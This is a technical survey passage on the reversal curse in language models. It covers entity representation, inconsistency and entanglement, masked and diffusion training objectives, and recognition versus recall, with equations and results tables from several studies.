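Training that encourages such connections can also produce false ones. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, on text about invented people. For some of these people, the text paired the country where they lived with a programming language, such as France with Java. The models often extended the pattern to other people in the same country, even though where someone lives doesn't determine which language they use. Minimizing the nuclear norm favors shared patterns whether or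 not the connection is true, so it can help a model find Bob's wife but can also lead it to make false claims about other people.

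## Entities as single symbols and entities as names

The one-layer model that Hanlin Zhu and colleagues analysed could not learn that two relations are inverses, because it ignored the relation in the question. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun tested whether full transformers can learn this from examples. Standard transformers learned to reverse facts that they had seen in only one direction when the training data represented each person or thing as a single symbol, but failed when the same entities had two-token names.

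The training data included facts about some entities in both directions, to teach the model the rule that one relation is the inverse of the other. It included facts about the remaining entities in one direction only, and the model was tested on the missing direction. In the successful version, each entity had its own embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns for that symbol alone.

None of these reverse answers was a training target, so a missing term in the loss does not by itself make a model fail. Training on facts about other entities in both directions can make up for the missing term, at least when entities are single symbols, but it does not always help. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues trained 24-layer models on 140 pairs in both orders, and the models still failed. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a next-token model from scratch on 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in only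 one, and its accuracy on the missing direction was still close to 0%.

### Names of two tokens

Writing an entity as two tokens instead of one does not change any fact about it, so the failure must come from how the model processes names. The same problem may explain why training on 50,000 invented people did not help Allen-Zhu and Li's models. The training data had many two-way examples, but every person's name had several words. Ma and colleagues found a similar effect with identity statements, which worked almost perfectly for one-token names but rarely for three-token names.

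However, long names do not always prevent reversal. Kim and colleagues used three-word names such as "Emily Scott Wall", and some of their next-token models supplied the missing parents almost perfectly. Two features of their data made the task easier. All members of a family shared the last two words of their names, so the model could copy those from the question and only had to find the first name. Each training document also contained all the stated facts about one family, in 1,000 different orders. In a document about a complete family, "Kyle's father is Justin" could come after "Justin's son is Kyle", so the model could train on reversing a fact that was still in context.

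The result for two-token names therefore shows only that models can fail on multi-token names under conditions in which they succeed with single symbols, not that they always fail on such names.

### Inconsistency

Wang and Sun propose two causes of the reversal curse, inconsistency and entanglement. Inconsistency means that a model represents an entity in one place when it reads the name and in another, unconnected place when it predicts the name.

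Suppose a model learns that Alice Smith's husband is Bob Jones. To produce his name, it has to make "Bob" probable before either part of the name has appeared, and then make "Jones" probable after "Bob". When a later question begins with "Bob Jones", the model reads both tokens and combines them into a representation of the person. A rule for reversing facts can work only if the model treats the Bob it predicts and the Bob it reads as the same person. The next-token loss doesn't require this, because each prediction can be right without it.

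Representing an entity as a single symbol avoids much of the difficulty, because the model doesn't have to assemble the entity from parts and can use the same embedding to read the symbol and to predict it.

Grosse and colleagues similarly proposed that a model's lower layers process the words it has read while its upper layers produce the next word. Identity statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" may help by linking these two processes.

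An experiment suggests that models which can reverse facts have made this connection. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of each model on a single statement that gave a woman a new husband. They made 50 such changes in each model, starting from the original weights each time. In models that could reverse facts, the change usually carried over to questions about the new husband's wife and children. Models that could not reverse facts learned the new statement just as well, but their answers to the related questions almost never changed.

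### Entanglement

Entanglement means that training on one entity also changes the representations of others. The equation for a single gradient step shows why. Let φ(e) be the list of activations that the name of entity e produces in one layer. The next layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights W to get the entity's representation:

c(e) = W φ(e)

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to c(e), and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training on a fact about e changes the weights by

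ΔW = −η g φ(e)ᵀ

Every other entity passes through the same weights, so the representation of an entity e′ changes too:

Δc(e′) = ΔW φ(e′) = −η g [φ(e) · φ(e′)]

The term in brackets is the overlap, which is the sum of the products of the corresponding activations of e and e′.

For example, suppose one activation responds to "Alice", one to "Smith" and one to "Jones". Alice Smith has the activations (1, 1, 0) and Alice Jones has (1, 0, 1). Alice Smith's overlap with herself is 2 and with Alice Jones is 1. A training step on a fact about Alice Smith therefore moves the representation of Alice Jones half as far as that of Alice Smith, in the same direction, even though the fact has nothing to do with Alice Jones.

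If each entity is a separate symbol with its own activation, the overlap between any two is zero. A training step then changes only the representation of the entity in the training example.

Later training can correct some of the interference. If the data include the reverse fact about Alice Jones, the loss will rise when her representation moves to the wrong place, and further steps will move it back. Reverse facts held out of the training data don't get this correction.

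The equation describes one layer and treats the activations φ as fixed. In a full network, training also changes the earlier layers that produce those activations, so the interference can grow or shrink. Some overlap is necessary, because a model can apply what it has learned about "husband" to a new couple only if the new question activates some of the same weights. It is difficult to share what the model has learned about relations without mixing up the people.

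### Predicting a concept instead of its name

Wang and Sun built a model based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) to address inconsistency. A JEPA model predicts a representation of the answer rather than predicting its words the way a next-token model does.

To answer who Alice Smith's husband is, the model first turns the tokens of her name into a single vector that represents her. It then uses that vector and the relation to predict another vector, which should match the one it computes from the name "Bob Jones". Training brings these two vectors closer together. It must also keep the vectors of different entities apart, because a model that gave every entity the same vector would always find a perfect match. The answer is the entity whose vector best matches the prediction.

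The model uses the same vector space to represent Bob when his name appears in the input and to predict him as an output, so learning about him in one role can help in the other. With this design, the model learned to reverse facts.

The JEPA model differs from the next-token model in several ways. It predicts whole entities, and it picks an answer from known candidates instead of writing a name token by token. Its success shows that a transformer can learn reversal with this design, but doesn't establish that inconsistency is why the next-token model failed.

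The evidence for entanglement comes from variations on the design:

| Change | Effect on reverse queries |
|---|---|
| More layers | Worse |
| More entities sharing parts of their names | Worse |
| Wider layers | Slightly better |
| Memory layers | Much better |

Each added layer passes all the entities through another set of shared weights, so the decline with depth is consistent with entanglement. But deeper models can also be harder to train for other reasons. The test with shared name parts is more specific to entanglement, because sharing a first or last name directly increases the overlap in the equation.

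Wider layers should reduce accidental overlap. Two random vectors with d entries typically overlap by about 1/√d relative to their lengths, so a layer must be four times as wide to halve the overlap. Width does not reduce overlap that comes from a shared name, since both names still activate whatever responds to "Alice". The small gains are therefore not surprising.

A memory layer also reduces overlap, by holding a large table of entries and using only the few that best match each input. A training step changes only the entries in use, so two entities that use different entries do not interfere with each other in that layer. If each entity used 32 random entries out of a million, two entities would share about 0.001 entries on average.

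Wider layers and memory layers both add many weights, but width has only a small effect. This is evidence against attributing the improvement from memory layers to model size. Together with the test on shared names, that improvement is good evidence that interference between entities limits reversal in these models.

### Reversal in arithmetic

Wang and Sun also applied reversal to arithmetic problems in which the model has to use stored facts. Forward chaining, one way to solve such a problem, starts from the known quantities, works out what follows from them and repeats until it reaches the answer.

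Suppose a model has learned "The total cost is the price times the number of items." To get from a known price and number to the total, it has to go against the order of the sentence, which puts the total first. A model that can only go from the total to the price and number could work backwards from a question about the total, but it could not start from the price and number and find the quantity they determine.

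A long problem takes many such steps, and mistakes would accumulate if a solver always took its first candidate. A solver could do better by keeping several candidates and checking each one.

### Finding the concepts in ordinary text

The authors acknowledge that the design is given the locations of the concepts and assumes that each concept has one name. Neither condition holds in ordinary text.

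Because of the first limit, someone has to mark which tokens form a name before training starts. Golovneva and colleagues faced the same slow task when they kept names whole in reversed text. People and places are also easier to identify than other concepts. In "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the concept could be the film, the director or the whole description. A language model would have to work out such boundaries itself and represent the same concept the same way every time.

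The second limit removes much of what makes real entities difficult. A text may refer to one person as "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", "Tom Cruise's mother" and "she", and the model would have to map all three to the same representation. Two people may also share a full name, and the model would then have to use the rest of the text to distinguish them. With one name per concept, the model can learn a fixed mapping from each name to its vector and never has to determine whom a phrase refers to.

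Wang and Sun describe their model as the first to break the reversal curse without special data augmentation or non-causal masking, which lets a model use later words when it predicts earlier ones. Unlike methods that add reversed text, their model applies what it learned from some entities to others. But the concepts are marked for the model, which does not happen in ordinary pretraining. The experiments therefore suggest what a language model would need to reverse facts, but not how it could learn this from raw text.

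### The binding problem

The paper's title refers to the binding problem in neuroscience and cognitive science. The brain processes an object's colour, shape and movement partly in different areas, and the problem is to explain how it combines these features into one object. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* traces the problem to Gestalt psychology, which studied how people group visual features into objects.

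*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this problem with fruit. Suppose a network has units for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". A red apple and a green pear together activate all four units, but so do a green apple and a red pear, so the activations don't indicate which color belongs to which fruit.

*The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* describes four kinds of binding problem: coordination, the unity of conscious perception, the binding of visual features, and variable binding, such as linking words to their places in a sentence. Variable binding is the closest to the reversal curse, because a model has to link each person to the role of husband or wife.

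Greff and colleagues use the term "binding problem" for neural networks' inability to combine information "dynamically and flexibly". They describe part of the problem as keeping the representations of separate entities from mixing. Such mixing closely resembles entanglement. They also count memory reconstruction among the binding problems studied in cognitive science, so applying the term to stored facts is reasonable.

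Unlike the network in the fruit example, which cannot keep track of objects in front of it, language models can usually reverse a fact when it is in context. They can link the right people to the right roles while reading, so a general inability to bind information cannot explain the reversal curse. The failure lies in how they use links learned in training.

Inconsistency and entanglement are specific claims about how a model represents entities, and researchers can test both without deciding whether they are binding problems. The term "binding problem" is more useful for finding older research on how a network can combine features without mixing up the objects they belong to.

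## Training models to fill in masked words

Wang and Sun trained a transformer to reverse facts by having it predict concepts, but someone had to mark the concepts first. Masked training doesn't require this marking. It hides some tokens of a text and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. If the text is "A is B" and the mask covers A, the model has to produce A from B, which next-token training on that text never requires.

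### One text, many orders

The chain rule can split the probability of a text in any order, not only from left to right. A text of three tokens has six possible orders, and one of them starts at the end:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₃) · p(x₁ | x₃) · p(x₂ | x₁, x₃)

Kitouni and colleagues use these orders to define what they call the factorization curse. Let σ₀ be the order in which a model learned to predict the tokens, and let σ be another order, where σ(t) is the position of the token that comes at step t. The model p_θ has the curse if

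∏ₜ p_θ(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(t−1)) ≠ ∏ₜ p_θ(x_σ₀(t) | x_σ₀(1), …, x_σ₀(t−1))

The reversal curse is the case where the training order σ₀ puts the source first but the query needs an order that starts with the target. Taken literally, the definition covers almost every model, because even a small mismatch counts. The mismatch is harmful when a model is accurate in its training order but performs poorly in another.

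One remedy is to draw a random order for each text and train the model to predict the tokens in that order. Kitouni and colleagues show that masking has the same effect on average. Stopping partway through a random order leaves the earlier tokens visible and the rest masked, and the model predicts each masked token from the visible ones. All stopping points are equally likely, so the masked share of the text varies evenly between almost nothing and everything, which is called uniform-rate masking. BERT, a widely used masked model from 2018, instead hides a fixed 15% of the tokens.

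Kitouni and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of invented keys and values, each several tokens long. The models trained on all the pairs and on some of the queries, and the test used the remaining queries:

| Training | Forward queries | Reverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 100% | 0% |
| Next-token, with token-reversed copies | 100% | 0% |
| Masked, fixed rate | 21% | 22% |
| Masked, uniform rate | 100% | 100% |

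The methods used different types of network, but the results were consistent when Kitouni and colleagues ran all of them on the same type.

A model could solve this task by assuming that every relation works both ways. To rule that out, Kitouni and colleagues built chains of three entities, A → B → C, and asked what follows B and what precedes it. A model that ignores the direction of the arrow cannot choose between A and C. A next-token model trained with copies that reversed the order of whole entities answered only about half the queries correctly and drew the wrong inference in 44% of cases. It failed because a reversed copy of "A → B" looks just like a claim that B leads to A. When a marker set off the reversed copies, the model made no errors. A model trained with uniform-rate masking scored 100% in both directions without a marker, because masking leaves the words in their original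 places.

### The share of masked tokens

A fixed rate of 15% rarely hides a whole name. If the program masks each token independently, it hides all five tokens of a five-token name about once in 13,000 times (0.15⁵). Otherwise, the model can use the visible part of the name, instead of the description, to restore the rest. A rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 100% hides the whole name one time in six. Fixed-rate training also gives a model little practice at producing text when none of it is visible yet, which may be why it did badly even on forward queries. Kitouni and colleagues tried fixed rates of 15%, 40% and 85%, and all three gave lower, noisier scores than the uniformly drawn rate.

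On more realistic text, uniform-rate masking helped less. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on biographies of 10,000 invented people and asked for the full name given only the birth date. Uniform-rate masking scored 68% on this task, while training on reversed text had scored near zero in experiments by Golovneva and colleagues. On Wikipedia passages, small models trained from scratch answered 7.9% of reverse queries correctly with uniform-rate masking and 4.3% with next-token training. The masked model did worse on forward queries, at 11% compared with 14%.

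The rate matters less for a model that can already generate text. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, made an early comparison of training objectives using GLM, a model that supports both next-token training and filling in masked spans. They fine-tuned it on the name-first celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. They also adapted Llama, which normally sees only earlier words, so that it could use words on both sides during fine-tuning:

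| Model | Fine-tuning | Forward queries | Reverse queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next-token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Masked spans | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next-token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Masked spans | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next-token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Masked tokens | 69.7% | 68.3% |

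The GLM results are strong evidence that the training objective matters, since the model and the facts were the same. Llama learned to reverse facts with a fixed masking rate of 15%, and rates up to 45% worked about as well. Half of its training steps were ordinary next-token steps, which preserved its ability to write normally.

The method failed on description-first facts, where the reverse query gives the name and asks for the description. Training made the right description more probable, but the model hardly ever produced it exactly. Lv and colleagues suggest this is because the model had learned in pretraining that one person fits many descriptions. They also tried a more practical task, training Llama on ordinary maths problems and testing it on problems that gave the answer and asked for one of the starting numbers. Masking raised accuracy only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

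### From "[mask] is B" to "B is [mask]"

Jeon and colleagues point out that masking gives the model practice at producing A from B, but that this does not fully explain why it helps. In training, the model restores A in "[mask] is B", where B comes after the blank, whereas a reverse query has the form "B is [mask]", where B comes before it. These are different inputs, and the loss on the first contains no term for the second.

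Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer with a one-layer model that separates what the model stores from how it finds it. At a masked position, each possible answer gets a score. The score for A is

score(A) = Σₖ αₖ · Y(A, xₖ)

The sum runs over the tokens in the input. Y(A, B) is a learned number that measures how strongly the presence of B supports the answer A. The attention weight αₖ determines how much the token at position k counts, and the weights add up to 1. In many current models, position affects only the attention weights, so Y(A, B) is the same whether B comes before or after the blank.

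Training on "[mask] is B" changes this number in a predictable direction. If B appears once and receives attention α, the gradients of the loss are

∂L/∂Y(A, B) = −α · (1 − p(A))

∂L/∂Y(C, B) = α · p(C), for any wrong answer C

Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives A a probability of 0.1 and a wrong answer, C, a probability of 0.3. The gradients are −0.45 for A and +0.15 for C. Training moves each number against its gradient, so Y(A, B) rises and Y(C, B) falls. The amount of attention changes the size of the step but never its sign. Next-token training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) instead. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved this weight asymmetry.

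The reverse query uses the same Y(A, B), with its own attention weight α′ and its own probabilities p′. Jeon and colleagues multiply the gradients of the two losses with respect to everything stored for B, and get

α · α′ · [(1 − p(A)) · (1 − p′(A)) + Σ p(C) · p′(C)]

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. Every term is positive, so a small training step on this stored evidence lowers the loss for "B is [mask]" as well as for "[mask] is B". The result does not say how large the improvement is, and it leaves out the effect of training on the attention weights.

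If the model gives B almost no attention when B comes before the blank, the stored evidence is of little use. Jeon and colleagues therefore studied whether attention carries over from one arrangement to the other under two position encodings, rotary and ALiBi. Rotary encoding turns the vectors that determine attention by an angle that depends on the distance between two tokens. Under an assumption about the vectors that they call an idealisation, they prove that, for rotary encoding, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, with a correlation of at least 0.337 for distances up to 50 tokens. ALiBi only adds to the score a number that depends on the distance, so the correlation is perfect.

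### One-layer tests

To test the account, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences such as "0d0D", in which every lowercase letter has an uppercase partner and zeros fill the other places. The lowercase letter always came first in training. The test put the uppercase letter first and asked for the lowercase one:

| Model | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
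|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Masked, absolute positions | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| Masked, rotary encoding | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Absolute encoding adds a token's position to its vector, so the evidence B provides depends on B's position, and less of it carries over when the order is reversed. All the masked models scored above 97% when the letters kept their training order, so they had learned the pairs equally well. The ranking is good evidence for the explanation because only the encoding changed.

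A model that ignored word order completely would get every answer right in this test, so ALiBi's near-perfect score does not show that it is the best encoding for language. With real sentences, ignoring word order would turn "femp are more dangerous than glon" into the false claim that glon are more dangerous than femp. Jeon and colleagues give a similar warning, and add that their theory explains how a model can reuse evidence but not how it learns what an inverse relation means.

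They also looked for the same effects in LLaDA, a masked model with 8 billion parameters, while they fine-tuned it on facts in one order. Attention scores in the two arrangements were positively correlated, the gradients pointed in similar directions, and the correct reverse answers became more likely. These measurements fit the theory but do not show that it is the whole explanation, because a deep network could transfer what it learned in other ways that also align the gradients.

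### The words a model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined which part of masked training is necessary. They compared a bidirectional masked model with an ordinary next-token model that reads a masked copy of each sentence before the full sentence. For the fact "A > B", the next-token model might read "[mask] > B" and then produce "A > B". It has already read B when it produces A, so next-token training also covers the missing direction, from B to A.

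The training data gave many facts in both orders, to show that the relations were reversible. The test facts appeared in the forward order only. In a further version of the training, the mask never covered the source:

| Facts | Bidirectional masked model | Next-token model with masked copies | Source never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
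| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Seeing words on both sides is therefore not enough. The models in the last column could use B when restoring other words, but they never had to produce A.

Training a model to produce A was not always enough either. With the abstract symbols, the next-token model had some success if the mask sometimes covered the source. The bidirectional model succeeded reliably only when the mask could cover the source and the target.

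In the opposite experiment, the mask covered A and the relation but never B. The bidirectional model used B in every training step, yet it scored 0% when asked to complete "A >" with B, a forward query about a sentence it had been trained on many times. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that a model does not learn to produce a word that serves only as context for other predictions. They note that the same could happen when companies fine-tune chat models on questions and answers, because the loss often covers only the answer.

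The successful models had learned more than an association between A and B. Given "glon are more dangerous than", they never answered "femp", although training had linked the two words in the opposite order. This removes the worry about ALiBi for these models, at least on the abstract symbols and nonsense words that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested.

### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact once and use it both ways, or store each direction separately. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activations in each layer just before the model answered. They measured the distance between the activations for "A >", where the answer is B, and those for "B <", where the answer is A, as the angle between the two lists of numbers. Averaged over 20 facts, the two directions were far apart in both kinds of model. In the bidirectional model,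 a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

This result alone is weak evidence for separate storage. The model is about to produce different words in the two cases, so the activations should differ even if both answers come from the same memory.

A second test allowed for this by looking for a consistent difference between the activations for a fact and its reverse, like the fixed shifts that sometimes link word vectors. Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activations for each reversed fact, and separately those for other facts, from the activations for the original. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If reversal had its own characteristic direction, the classifier should have done better than the 50% expected from guessing.

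In the next-token model with masked copies, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. In the bidirectional model, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source. Neither model showed a recognisable "reverse this fact" step, which suggests that each had learned the reverse as a separate fact. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated link between the directions.

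A plot by Kitouni and colleagues suggests otherwise. In their task with three entities, the representations from uniform-rate masking formed a regular pattern, with similar shifts between related entities, including those in the test facts. The next-token model's representations formed disconnected groups. The plot shows only two dimensions of a small model's representations, so it is less informative than the classifier test, but some forms of masked training may produce more shared structure than others.

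### Shared storage and separate entries

The shared storage that Jeon and colleagues describe is compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe, because the two findings concern different pairs of questions. Jeon and colleagues compare two ways of asking for A given B, with the blank before or after B, and both ways use the same number, Y(A, B). Coda-Forno and colleagues compare asking for B given A with asking for A given B. In the one-layer model, those two questions also use separate numbers, Y(B, A) and Y(A, B).

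The one-layer model explains why accuracy fell to 0% when the mask never covered the source. Y(A, B) rises only when the model has to predict A from a context that includes B. Without such training steps, the model stores no evidence for the reverse query to retrieve. Masking therefore makes the model learn both directions from the same sentence, rather than teaching it to infer the reverse from the forward fact. Because the storage does not depend on position, the model can use the reverse direction in a new word order.

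However, the one-layer theory does not explain why the bidirectional model needed practice at producing the target as well as the source. It also predicts weak transfer in models that use absolute position encodings, yet BERT, which uses them, reached 86.4% on the invented celebrities. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave BERT some facts in both orders, which may have helped it overcome this weakness, since the one-layer models had no such examples.

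### Large diffusion models

Masked training can also produce a complete language model. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, with the loss

L = E[(1/t) · Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)]

E is the average over random maskings, and t is the masking rate, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sum runs over the masked tokens, and dividing by t makes up for there being fewer of them at low rates. To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a fully masked answer, predicts all the words at once, masks the least certain ones again and repeats. Such models are called diffusion models because they learn to undo a gradual loss of information, as image generators learn to remove noise.

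Nie, Zhu and colleagues report that LLaDA performed consistently in both directions and did better than GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. Such a comparison between finished models cannot isolate the objective, since their training data also differed. Jeon and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, fine-tuning five models on the same facts in one order only. The table gives their accuracy on reverse queries, averaged over three runs:

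| Model | Type | Child from parent to parent from child | Parent from child to child from parent | T-REx facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next-token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next-token | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The first column of scores is for the trained direction, and the second is for the tested one. T-REx is a collection of facts about many kinds of entities. The diffusion models did far better on every set, but they still got about half the reverse queries about families wrong. These queries are about the families of real celebrities, so the models may have learned some of the correct answers in pretraining. Dream was a next-token model before its diffusion training, and Jeon and colleagues suggest this may explain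 its less even results.

Diffusion models have since grown. Nie, Min and colleagues (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained a successor, iLLaDA, on 12 trillion tokens, and *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes scaling to 100 billion weights. But the controlled reversal tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so it is unclear whether greater size helps with reversal.

### Failures that remain

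He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, studied why diffusion models still fail. They continued LLaDA's pretraining on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it to answer questions that gave A and asked for B. They tested four wordings:

| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
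| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

"Whose child is A?" is a forward query, because it gives the source and asks for the target. The model did as badly on it as on the harder of the two reverse queries. Much of the drop therefore comes from unfamiliar wording, as it did in Jang and colleagues' experiments on capitals. Direction mattered much more for facts about companies and their chief executives. LLaDA answered the two forms of forward query correctly 83.7% and 77.8% of the time, but the two forms of reverse query only 0.35% and 0.29% of the time.

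He and colleagues propose three causes. The model may restore the parts of a name separately and get some wrong, as when it wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". The training data may favour one direction. The model may also not have learned how a relation and its inverse are connected.

Another possible cause is how they fine-tuned the model. They masked only the answers, so for 50 passes through the data they trained LLaDA to produce the target and never the source. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal fails completely when only the target is masked. The earlier pretraining stage masked both names, but it lasted only three passes. iLLaDA's fine-tuning masks both questions and answers, which would train a model in both directions, but Nie, Min and colleagues do not report a reversal test.

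He and colleagues tried a remedy that masks whole names together, adds reversed statements and trains the model to fill in the inverse relation, as in "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's [mask]." It raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" from 46.7% to 49.8%, and on one form of the company question from 0.35% to 2.7%. Dream's reverse accuracy rose from 21.3% to 23.7%. He and colleagues call the method effective, but these gains are small. The added reversed statements covered 200 of the 1,513 families, or 13%. If the test included those families, the model could have gained three points just by memorising some of the answers. The method also needs facts in a structured form, which ordinary web text does not provide.

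### The cost of diffusion models

Restoring any part of a text from any other part is harder than predicting the next word. Kitouni and colleagues found that reverse accuracy in the biography test kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%, so a model may need much more training before the benefit appears.

An earlier study estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computing as next-token training to reach the same likelihood. Nie, Zhu and colleagues question the importance of this gap, because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the quantity that the next-token loss measures directly, and because likelihood is an indirect guide to performance on tasks. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) adds that the estimate does not separate the effects of computing and data, since more computing also means more text when each text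 is used only once. When text is limited, diffusion models can keep learning from up to 100 passes over the same text, compared with about four for next-token models. They may therefore suit small collections of valuable documents better than the estimate implies.

Answering questions can also take more computation. A next-token model can store its intermediate results for the words it has processed, because later words do not change them. In LLaDA, each restored word can affect every other position, so the original version had to process the whole text again at every step. Newer versions reuse some intermediate results.

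Before instruction training, iLLaDA averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests, slightly above Qwen 2.5 7B's 63.3. After instruction training, it averaged 67.1 on a set of seven tests, ten points below Qwen's 77.1. Nie, Min and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen received and iLLaDA did not.

### Masked fine-tuning of ordinary models

An ordinary model can get much of the benefit without becoming a diffusion model. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) introduced the method of putting a masked copy before the full text. They give the model a document with a random 5% to 95% of its tokens masked, ask it to restore the original, and compute the usual next-token loss on the restored text.

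They tested the method on the invented celebrities, on 100 invented biographies and on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025, with only one wording of each text. The scores below are for reverse queries and measure the share of the words in the right answer that the model produced:

| Model and training | Name-first celebrities | Description-first celebrities | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
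| Llama 8B, standard | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| Llama 8B, reversed text with names kept whole | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama 8B, masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 92.3% | 59.8% | 93.0% |
| LLaDA 8B, diffusion training | 91.3% | 79.0% | 69.6% | 77.8% |

Masked fine-tuning also helped with forward queries. Llama's score on name-first celebrities rose from 37.4% to 65.8%, and on biographies from 12.1% to 97.1%. Standard fine-tuning reached high forward scores on these two sets only with added paraphrases.

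Pan and colleagues tested whether any extra text before the document would have the same effect. Replacing the masked copy with random tokens lowered the scores to the level of standard fine-tuning. An unmasked copy also failed, because the model could simply repeat it. The benefit therefore depends on restoring missing words from the remaining ones. A fixed masking rate of 50% or 75% could work as well as a random one, which fits the results of Lv and colleagues for models that can already write.

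The scores are somewhat inflated because half of a two-word name counts as half correct and each figure comes from the best point in a training run. Coda-Forno and colleagues used the same method on Gemma 3 and reached only 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the nonsense words, so the method's success may vary considerably with the model and the facts.

Reading each document twice roughly doubles the computing per training step, from about 92 to 199 trillion operations in the Wikipedia test. Peak memory rose from 37.9 to 51.1 gigabytes, but each step took only about a fifth longer. Pan and colleagues report that the model needed fewer than half as many steps, so the total computing was similar. The method also requires no paraphrases, and answering questions takes no more computing than before because the finished model still generates text one token at a time.

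## Recognising an answer and recalling it

Masked training helps a model produce the source of a fact when given only the target. A model that cannot do this may still recognise the source among several options. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin and colleagues tested both abilities on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues' original recall test. They found that models often recognised names they could not recall. They also found models that recalled a name almost every time but could not pick it from a list of four.

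They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on the name-first and description-first facts, leaving out those that the original data gave in both orders. The test covered every celebrity in both directions, with open questions and with four-option multiple choice. The wrong options came from the same set of 30 facts as the right one. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, averaged over three training runs:

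| Order in training | Recall the name | Pick the name | Recall the description | Pick the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% | 4.9% | 28.1% |

The other models behaved similarly. On name-first facts, the six models scored 0.3–3.9% for recalling the name and 64.8–78.3% for picking it from multiple-choice options. On description-first facts, they scored 84.6–94.2% for recalling the name and 22.3–31.4% for picking it. Mistral-7B-Instruct was the most extreme case. It recalled the description-first names best, but its multiple-choice score on them was below the 25% expected from guessing.

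### Two opposite gaps

Guessing can raise a multiple-choice score. If a model can identify the right answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct recognised about 71% of the name-first names but could recall almost none of them, while it recognised about 9% of the description-first names and could recall 86.1%.

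The failure on description-first facts is the more surprising of the two, because the model could have answered the question as if it were open-ended and then looked for that name in the list.

The same models could answer multiple-choice questions about name-first facts, so the format did not cause the failure. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not help. Fine-tuning changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most two points, so their general ability to answer such questions was intact. Larger models failed as well. LLaMA3-70B-Instruct scored 95.8% when it had to recall the names of description-first celebrities but 26.7% when it had to pick them from the options.

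### A habit of starting from names

Lin and colleagues attribute both gaps to a "thinking bias", the model's habit of starting from names. When a multiple-choice question contains names, the model tries to recall what it knows about them and compares this with the description in the question. For name-first facts, recalling a description from a name is a forward query. Asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model can recall a description for each of the four names and choose the one that fits.

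For description-first facts, the same steps are reverse queries, so the names don't help the model recall anything useful. The model would do better to start from the description, as it does when the question is open and contains no name to start from.

To look for the habit, Lin and colleagues told four of the fine-tuned models to write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing an option. They then counted how often the written fact began with a name. They also tested the original chat models, without fine-tuning, on 149 real celebrities such as J.K. Rowling, all of whom the models could identify from a description. The table gives the range across the four models:

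| Facts | Question gives the name | Question gives the description |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 100% | 82.1–97.4% |
| Description first | 90.1–99.1% | 70.5–89.0% |
| Real celebrities | 96.8–99.8% | 90.9–98.0% |

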